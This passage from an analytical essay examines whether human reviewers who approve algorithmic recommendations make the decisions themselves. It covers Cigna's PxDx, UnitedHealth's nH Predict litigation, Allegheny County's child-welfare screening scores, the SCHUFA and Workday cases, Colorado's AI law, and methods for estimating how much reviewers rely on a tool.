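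Cigna's doctors may have felt hurried on longer reviews too. Debby Day, who reviewed claims there for 15 years, says her bosses pressed her to work faster because she cleared fewer cases than other doctors. According to Newser, she retired in 2022 after Cigna put her on a performance improvement program. The company calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the monthly scorecards on which Cigna tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled.

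### nH Predict and the *Lokken* lawsuit

The dispute over UnitedHealth is mainly about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility by comparing her with similar past patients. nH Predict produced the 16.6-day estimate for Frances Walter.

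In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in November 2023, patients and families of deceased patients allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that employees had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that the company disciplined and fired those who deviated.

One percent of a 16.6-day estimate is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, reviewers had almost no discretion. If it applied to an average over many patients, a reviewer could allow one patient several extra days as long as others left early, but she could not act on her judgment if most of her patients needed longer than the software predicted.

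UnitedHealth has called the allegations unfounded and insists that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process in more detail. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stays. They can approve coverage but not deny it. When they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict."

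If this is accurate, the sign-off defense is a good one here, because the doctor has other evidence and doesn't use the estimate. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Walter's case, where a medical director cited the estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage, but one case can't establish what 122 doctors usually do.

The tool could also affect a denial even if no doctor relies on it. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. Suppose an estimate of 16 days leads a coordinator to schedule a review for day 14 instead of day 21. The medical director may then use only her own judgment to end coverage on day 15, but without the software she would not have considered the question that week. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their clinical judgment to set the schedule and that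 Medicare rules require periodic assessments anyway, so the effect may be small.

The courts have not yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The company could argue that a physician's approval keeps that promise. The plaintiffs would presumably answer that a physician who only approves the software's estimate has not made a decision. Tunheim did not have to choose between these readings because he was deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

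In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records about evaluations, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. Those records should be the best evidence of whether reviewers were penalized for departing from the estimates. Elkins did not require the company to disclose the software's source code, and she did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

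Her order cites a 2024 Senate report finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but naviHealth's reviewers and software were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth denies. Even if correct, the figure covers only the patients who appealed.

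In its latest pleading, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (September 4, 2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the 1% target and about discipline. It also argues that the plaintiffs or third parties caused or contributed to any injuries, though defendants commonly plead this before they have evidence for it.

Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may change. At a September 1 hearing, Elkins gave the plaintiffs more time to disclose their experts and asked both sides for a joint proposal on extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

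### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a bad recommendation comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate the risk that a child will be reported again or removed from home. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the family.

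If the tool scores a child's risk of removal at 18 or higher, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in." Despite the name, a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, for example about a family's past contact with the county, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Deliberately showing workers false scores about real children would have been unethical, so this fault provided a rare natural experiment. The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required workers to investigate.

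Workers responded to the tool by choosing different reports to investigate. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county investigated as many as it had staff for. But among reports whose correct score would have made them mandatory screen-ins, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%. If nothing else changed, the tool accounts for at least 13 of every 71 investigations in this group, or about 18%.

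Workers still rejected about a third of the reports that the tool had labeled mandatory to investigate, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They investigated 66% of all reports with that label, but 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.

Workers were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. The workers had apparently recognized risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

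This is good evidence for the sign-off defense. The county could truthfully have said that its workers used their own judgment in many of these reports, including some in which the worker happened to agree with the score. But this would not have been true of all of them, since the tool changed which families the county investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the workers as able to correct for the miscalculated scores, but the workers may not have known that any score was wrong. They could look up the same county records that the tool was supposed to use, and the fault did not affect what they saw. A worker who read that a family had several past reports might have investigated for that reason and paid little attention to the score. This would support the sign-off defense as well as spotting the error would, because in both cases her decision rested on something other than the score.

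Two details weaken the finding somewhat. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they screened in overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. The recalculation may also have used information that was not available when the call came in. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that records change as a case develops, for instance when officials identify a different person as the abuser. If an investigation added worrying facts to a family's record, the recalculated score would be higher and the worker's decision to investigate would look wiser than it was. They think such changes mattered much less than the faulty queries, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

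### Low scores and decisions not to act

A recommendation can contribute to harm by leading officials to open an investigation or deny payment, but also by leading them to do nothing. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that an abuser will attack a woman again. Officers record facts about the abuse and the people involved, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger, but they reportedly accept the software's level 95% of the time. If an officer doesn't raise a level that is too low, the woman may not get the protection she needs.

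An officer has to act to raise the level but not to accept it, so one who carefully concludes that a low level is right leaves the same record as one who never thinks about it. The 95% agreement rate counts both, so it doesn't prove that officers rely on the recommendation.

In an invented case, VioGén rates a woman as low risk, police phone her occasionally but don't patrol her street, and her husband kills her a month later. The husband is a cause of her death and bears the blame for it. The low score is also a but-for cause if the police would have protected her more without it and that protection would have saved her. It is not a but-for cause if the officer had judged from her statement alone that she was in little danger, or if the husband would have reached her despite a patrol.

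If an officer left the level alone because the software's score reassured him, the score contributed to her death through his inaction. The police might answer that he was free to raise the level and chose not to, but that would only establish who had authority.

In Allegheny County, workers investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, which suggests that a low score doesn't always stop workers from investigating. That rate is not directly comparable with the 5% of cases in which Spanish officers reportedly change the level, because Allegheny workers could order an investigation without disputing the score, while Spanish officers have to replace the software's assessment with their own.

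### How working conditions differ

The two insurers and the child welfare hotline have the clearest records of how reviewers work:

| Condition | Cigna's PxDx | naviHealth | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | Unknown | Not measured, but enough to look up records |
| Other information | No patient records, according to former employees; Cigna disputes that doctors don't examine claims | Medical directors see clinical information, according to UnitedHealth | The call and the county's records |
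| Power to refuse | Unclear in practice | Coordinators can only approve; medical directors can approve or deny | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| Penalty for disagreeing | None documented, but monthly scorecards count cases handled | Discipline or dismissal, according to the plaintiffs; UnitedHealth denies it | None known beyond seeking approval |

Only some of these differences rest on firm evidence. The time per case at Cigna comes from the company's own records, and the refusals in Allegheny County come from thousands of decisions. The penalties at naviHealth are still only alleged. Spanish officers can refuse a recommendation and draw on what the woman tells them, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how long they spend on each case or whether anyone penalizes them for raising a level.

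The claim that working conditions explain why some reviews are more thorough is an inference. The researchers in Allegheny County could not vary the conditions one at a time. The tasks also differ, since checking whether a blood test matches a diagnosis is not much like judging whether a child is in danger. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on software, and having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less.

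The inference about Cigna hardly needs a comparison, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Even with complete freedom to refuse, a PxDx reviewer would have had no way of knowing which denials to refuse. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation, but they could use the call and the records to judge when to seek it. Having other information and enough time to use it therefore probably matters more than having a formal power to override.

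Experience may matter too. The Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they already knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. Their data end in 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool was introduced, which is too early to tell.

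## When does the law look past the human who approved the decision?

Cigna's doctors and Allegheny County's call workers differed greatly in how carefully they reviewed cases, but in both places a human approved the result. Many laws on automated decisions apply only if software makes the decision or plays a large enough part in it. An organization can therefore try to avoid such a law by having an employee approve each result. Whether this works depends mostly on how the law describes the employee's role.

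### How automated a decision has to be

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that national law authorizes, and for people who consent. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click to approve a decision, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

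Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision similarly counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. But the Act also made such decisions easier to justify, so a British company now has less reason to pretend that a human was involved.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human is involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that provision. The rules therefore don't apply when a manager meets all three conditions, even if she is persuaded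 by the score every time.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer weights the score at 30% and the interview and résumé at 35% each, the law doesn't apply, although the score will determine the outcome of many close contests.

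Employers mostly judge for themselves whether the New York law covers them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 of the bias audits and 13 of the applicant notices that the law requires. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had concluded that their recruiters had enough discretion to make them exempt. A rejected applicant can't tell either, because an employer that considers itself exempt will see no duty to tell her about the tool.

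The EU AI Act is harder to avoid by adding a human reviewer. It lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making." This exemption is meant for tasks such as narrow procedural or preparatory ones. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that scores individual defendants or applicants would normally stay covered even if a human carefully reviewed its scores.

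| Law | When it applies | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027 |
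| New York City Local Law 144 | Output used to "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Listed uses, unless the system does not materially influence decisions | High-risk duties not yet in effect |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | AI is a "substantial factor" in the decision | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Output "materially influences" the decision | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

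A loan refusal that is not solely automated may still have the score as a but-for cause.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about a company that supplies credit scores, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate the probability that the person will repay a loan.

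In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions.

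The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The judges thought "decision" was broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's software did this automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end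 a contract with the person.

They were also worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone was treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would never have to explain its scores under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated them, so OQ could be left without an explanation she had a right to.

This reasoning is a strong answer to a supplier that says its customers decide. The CJEU didn't have to find that bank employees were careless or that they lacked the power to lend to someone with a low score. It accepted that the bank acts later, but treated the score itself as a decision. More careful review by loan officers would therefore help SCHUFA only if they stopped giving its scores so much weight.

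The factual basis is weaker than the legal reasoning. Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, but that does not show that they rely on the score, since they may have refused some of those applicants for low incomes or unpaid debts. The CJEU had to accept the finding because its task was to interpret the law. In another case, a scoring company could still argue that its customers treat the score as a minor factor.

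The ruling also didn't make credit scoring illegal or award OQ anything. The National Law Review notes that the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The judges in Wiesbaden had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score, not its creation.

### Later rulings, and Uber's reviewers

On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that the reasoning could apply beyond credit, since AI systems are often used to prepare decisions in the same way, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a tool that the public employment service used to estimate job seekers' prospects. The service had argued that its advisers made the final decisions. The court overturned a judgment in the service's favor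 and asked for findings on how much the estimates determined what the advisers did.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU built on its earlier ruling. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Eric Loomis did not get even this indirect check on how COMPAS had scored him.

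An Amsterdam appeals court took a different approach in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, by examining the reviewers and what they had done. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that specialists on its risk team had reviewed each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not made clear how qualified the specialists were or how much they had contributed, and that nobody had given the drivers a hearing first. They concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

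Uber lost mainly because it could not document its reviews. This seems fair, since only Uber could have known what its employees looked at. But it means the ruling doesn't establish that the software was wrong about the drivers, or that a proper review would have saved their accounts.

A company with only a token reviewer is in the same position as Uber in the Dutch ruling. Under the EU ruling, even a careful review doesn't take a third party's score outside Article 22 if the reviewer gives that score great weight.

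### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has come closest to writing a test of reliance into a statute. Its 2024 law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including AI whose output was only capable of altering the outcome. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies where software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

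An applicant would struggle to prove that a score affected the outcome, because the evidence is in the company's files and its employees' memories. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) therefore proposed presuming that a software's score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if two conditions are met. The decision must be consistent with the output, and the decision-maker must have either seen the output or seen information that it filtered. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence.

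In August the department asked for comments on two versions of the test. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant when her concerns add up, in effect, to ten points. His low income counts for five, his missed payments for three and the software's score for three, so she refuses him. Without the score, she would have lent him the money. Under the first version, the score doesn't become trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, it may be trivial if independent factors "played a significantly larger role," and here they supplied eight of the eleven points. The second version could therefore exempt a score that was a but-for cause of the refusal.

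The versions also differ in the evidence a company would use. Under the first, it can show that the decision-maker never viewed the output, or that she recorded her own judgment before receiving it. Under the second, it can show that she analyzed other substantial information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. A well-trained loan officer could meet all of those conditions and still let the score decide a close case. But the second version rewards companies for giving reviewers the information and authority they need, and recording a judgment first is impractical for an employer that uses software to sort thousands of applications.

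The department's interim draft of October 6 appears to combine the two. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft's factors include whether the decision-maker consulted the output, whether she independently analyzed the primary evidence, whether staff have internal instructions to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software uses data that a person could not reasonably review.

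At a hearing on October 26, the two sides disagreed most about cases in which the software and an independent human review reach the same result. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers wanted the test to depend on actual reliance. They have a point, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and a company with good records of an independent review could rebut it. The department had not published final rules by November 3, and a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

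Colorado's law would not have helped most of the people in the cases above. It doesn't cover policing or criminal sentencing. It largely exempts health insurers, and the department has said it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review rules.

For discrimination suits brought under Colorado's existing laws, the Colorado General Assembly divided fault between the developer of the software and the company using it, and voided contracts that make one of them cover liability for the other's conduct. A developer is liable only if the customer used the product as intended and the output materially influenced the decision. The statute also bars any company from using the software's involvement as an excuse. So neither company can escape liability simply by blaming the other, but a developer can still win by showing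 that the human would have made the same decision without the output.

### *Staub* and the biased supervisor

US employment law had dealt with a similar argument before hiring software became common. *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist. Two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning for a violation that Staub said was invented, and the other later reported that he had disobeyed the warning. Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, reviewed his personnel file and fired him. Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to the military.

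An appeals court ruled for the hospital because Buck had looked into the matter and not relied entirely on the supervisors. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Buck's judgment was a cause of the firing, but that an injury can have more than one cause. The employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intending to get the employee punished, and the act is a proximate cause of the punishment, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

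An investigation by the final decision-maker protects the employer if she fires the person for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But the report can remain a cause of the firing if she takes it into account without determining that the firing was entirely justified apart from it.

*Staub*'s account of causation fits software well. Suppose a recruiter sees that a program has rated an applicant a poor fit, reads his résumé and rejects him because of a gap in his employment. The rating made no difference if she would have rejected anyone with that gap. But if she looked for a fault because of the rating, it contributed to the rejection even though her review was real. Courts can use *Staub* to separate these cases while still recognizing that the recruiter reviewed the application herself.

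The comparison fails on intent, because Staub's supervisors wanted him fired, whereas a program has no motive and its developers may never have heard of the applicant. So *Staub* offers little help to someone who claims that software unintentionally discriminated against them. That person would usually bring a disparate-impact claim, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

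The comparison also fails on liability, because the supervisors worked for the hospital, which was liable for what they did, while a software vendor is a separate company. *Staub* can help an applicant argue that the employer's recruiter doesn't break the causal chain, but the applicant needs another legal theory to hold the vendor liable.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers that used its recruiting platform. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says those employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

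Workday uses the sign-off defense. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports a spokesperson's statement that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control. The company also says it looks only at qualifications and tests its products for bias.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they delegate part of the traditional work of screening applicants to it. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had read his application. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes her decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. If the vendor avoids liability because the employer makes the decision, and the employer can say it merely used a neutral product, an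 applicant may have nobody to sue.

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim together. She found that Workday's sorting and ranking could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The approval was preliminary, and Workday can present evidence against it later. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to an announcement by the law firm Wiggins Childs (2026).

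According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. That argument could end the age claim regardless of who made the decision.

Lin's order of June 22, 2026, dealt more directly with the sign-off defense. Workday argued that it could not be liable under California's employment discrimination law if the employer using its software was not. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin rejected this argument because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination when it does employment-related work for the employer. She let most of the claims continue, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised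 it too late.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or how much recruiters depend on it. So far, Judge Lin has ruled only that the case can't be dismissed at the start just because employers have final authority over hiring.

Workday's defense may be much weaker for some applicants than for others. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and interviews ten people. She exercises judgment about those 50, but the person ranked 700th was rejected without anyone considering him. If the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and often picks people from the bottom of the list, Workday has a much better argument. Records of which applications recruiters opened should therefore be more informative than the customers' contractual right to hire whomever they like.

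### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green disagrees with the courts and legislatures above, which generally treat better human review as the solution. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's output, and some require meaningful human input.

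Green first argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He draws on experiments, including his own with Yiling Chen, in which people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong. He then argues that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe and helps an agency adopt it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here a legislature created it.

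The best counterexamples to Green's argument are Allegheny County's call workers, who rejected many mistaken scores, and Dane County's judges, who were more accurate than the PSA alone would have been. Reviewers with time, information and real authority can clearly do better than the argument implies.

But writing those conditions into a statute doesn't guarantee them. California requires a reviewer to analyze the relevant information but sets no minimum time for this. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is more demanding, since the reviewer must be trained, consider primary evidence and not "default to the system output." The interim draft would also protect reviewers from retaliation, according to Mondaq. But a consumer can get this review only by requesting it after a bad outcome, and only where it is "commercially reasonable." An applicant who doesn't know that software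 affected the decision is unlikely to ask.

Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review that case. This process would be slow, and a trial with a few trained officials might not predict how a busy office behaves two years later. Still, it would probably have stopped a design like PxDx, because no test could have shown that doctors can review a claim in 1.2 seconds. It would also have given Allegheny County a chance to prove that its workers were able to disagree with the tool.

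## How can an investigator tell whether the algorithm contributed?

Green proposes testing human oversight before an agency starts using a tool. After a decision has harmed someone, an investigator has to work backwards from that one decision. The person who signed it may believe that the software made no difference.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) in effect applies the but-for test to a single decision, treating an AI system as a cause if the person would have decided differently without the system. The investigator has to use whatever records exist to infer what the person would have decided.

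### Questions to ask about one case

It makes sense to ask about events in the order in which they happened, since an early answer can settle the matter.

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the output bring the person to attention? | Search and referral logs; the date when the person's name first appears in the file |
| What did the reviewer know apart from the output? | The file as it stood before she saw the output; logs of the documents she opened |
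| Did the output shape later evidence? | The date of each piece of evidence; emails; instructions to witnesses; successive drafts |
| Could the reviewer refuse, and how much time did she have? | Time stamps; override reasons; work targets; disciplinary records |
| What would probably have happened with a different output or none? | Notes and drafts from before she saw the output; her decisions in similar cases; a rerun of the software |

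If a man's name first appears in a police file after a face search returned it, and nothing else was leading officers toward him, the search result is almost certainly a but-for cause of what they did to him next. The investigator doesn't need to know what any officer was thinking. A defendant at a bail hearing or sentencing would have been in court without the algorithm, so the investigator has to go on to the other questions. Rankings of job applicants and estimates of how long patients will stay fall between these cases, and the best evidence of their influence is logs of what the software showed people and when.

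To find out what else the reviewer knew, an investigator needs the file as it was at the time. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drew on unusually good records of this kind from a bail trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from an electronic file without holding a hearing, so the researchers could obtain the charges, the officer's sworn account of the arrest and the other material available to the judge. Most files are added to after the decision, and an investigator can easily mistake a later addition for something the reviewer knew. An investigator can use access logs to rule out that the reviewer read a medical record, but not to confirm it, because a reviewer may open a record without reading it.

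The output can't have produced evidence that predates it, although it may have changed how the reviewer read that evidence. With later evidence, the investigator should ask whether anyone would have looked for it without the output, and whether the person who supplied it knew about the output. When she imagines the case without the output, she should also remove everything that depended on it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, would similarly let investigators replay an event with one agent suppressed or several suppressed together, because redundant agents can each look unimportant when only one is removed. By the same logic, an investigator who removes a face match should also remove the lineup that police held because of it.

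Time stamps are easy to obtain, but investigators can read too much into them. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds rules out a real review, but ten minutes doesn't prove that one took place, since the reviewer may have been on the phone. Many agencies ask for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, as Kentucky's bail law did. The file then contains reasons for the overrides but not for the agreements, which are usually the decisions in dispute. Requiring a short reason in both situations would fix this. Time stamps and override reasons are better evidence of whether the reviewer could have acted differently than of whether the output influenced her.

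An investigator can ask what would have happened with a correct score or with no score, and the answers can differ. Suppose the magistrate who jailed the warehouse worker would have released him if she had seen a correct, low score, but would have detained him out of caution if she had seen no score. The worker's complaint is that the score was wrong, so the fairer comparison is with the correct score. For someone who complains that the county should not have used a risk score at all, the fairer comparison is with a hearing without one.

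Investigators can sometimes rerun the software. *HANSARD* proposes saving the version of the model, its random settings and every response it received from other programs, so that a replay starts from the same conditions. If an exact replay is impossible, investigators would repeat the run many times and report a range of results. Such a log could establish what score the warehouse worker would have had without the other man's record, but not what the magistrate would have decided after seeing that score.

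The best evidence of whether the score influenced the official is something she wrote before she saw it. If she noted at 9:10 that she intended to detain a man and opened his score at 9:25, the score hardly explains the detention. If she instead changed a draft release order to a detention order at 9:26, that would be nearly as strong evidence that the score contributed. The times should come from the computer system, because anyone can backdate a note.

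### Why agreement is not reliance

The rate at which reviewers agree with the tool doesn't show how many decisions it changed, though officials often rely on that rate when they have no such notes. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 400 benefit claims and reviewers refuse 380 of them, an agreement rate of 95%. If reviewers would have refused 200 of the 400 without the tool, it changed 180 decisions, or 47% of the refusals. If they would have refused 370 anyway, it changed 10, or about 3%.

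These figures assume that the tool never turned a refusal into an approval. A recommendation to refuse could occasionally do that, for example if a reviewer distrusts the tool and looks harder for reasons to approve. Reviewers approved 20 of the 400 claims, so this happened at most 20 times. The tool could therefore have caused up to 200 refusals (53%) in the office that relied on it heavily and up to 30 (8%) in the other.

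That small correction could matter in court. Douer and Meyer (2023) point out in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that civil courts generally treat whatever is more than 50% likely as certain, and award damages in full or not at all. If the statistics were the only evidence, a 47% probability that the tool made the difference would mean that all 380 people refused in the heavily reliant office would lose, although the tool changed 180 of their decisions. At 53%, all of them would win.

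Real trials also show that the agreement rate is a poor measure of a tool's influence. In the Utah trial, chance determined whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment, the same tool that Dane County used. The counts and percentages that Imai and colleagues report imply that judges matched its recommendation on whether to release someone without cash bail in about 42% of cases when they had not seen it and 48% when they had. The agreement rate was much higher in Dane County, but seeing the recommendation raised it by a similar amount. Utah's judges agreed with the tool less often because they were harsher than it was, but it still changed at least six of every hundred decisions, so their lower agreement rate does not show that they were far more independent.

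In Utah, the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%, whereas it stayed the same in Dane County. The tool recommended release in roughly two-thirds of cases, so it had many more opportunities to make these judges lenient than to make them harsh.

An algorithm can change a decision without making it worse. *When is using AI the rational choice?* separates errors that a system caused from those that a person would have made anyway. If a doctor using image-reading software misses a cancer that she would have found alone, the paper calls this a counterfactual false negative. If she would have missed it anyway, the error is just as serious for the patient, but the software didn't cause it. The same distinction applies to correct decisions, since she may find some cancers only because of the software. An investigator of the 180 changed refusals would need to know how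 many of those claimants were entitled to benefits before calling the tool harmful.

### Three ways to estimate reliance

The file never includes the number of claims that reviewers would have refused without the algorithm's output. An agency can estimate that number by withholding the output for randomly chosen claims, randomly varying the output, or asking reviewers for a judgment before and after they see it.

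The Utah and Dane County trials withheld the algorithm's output from judges in randomly chosen cases. This method assumes that seeing the output in one case doesn't affect how a judge treats the next. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who gets a score for only half her defendants may ignore it to treat everyone alike, but she might come to depend on a score she saw every time.

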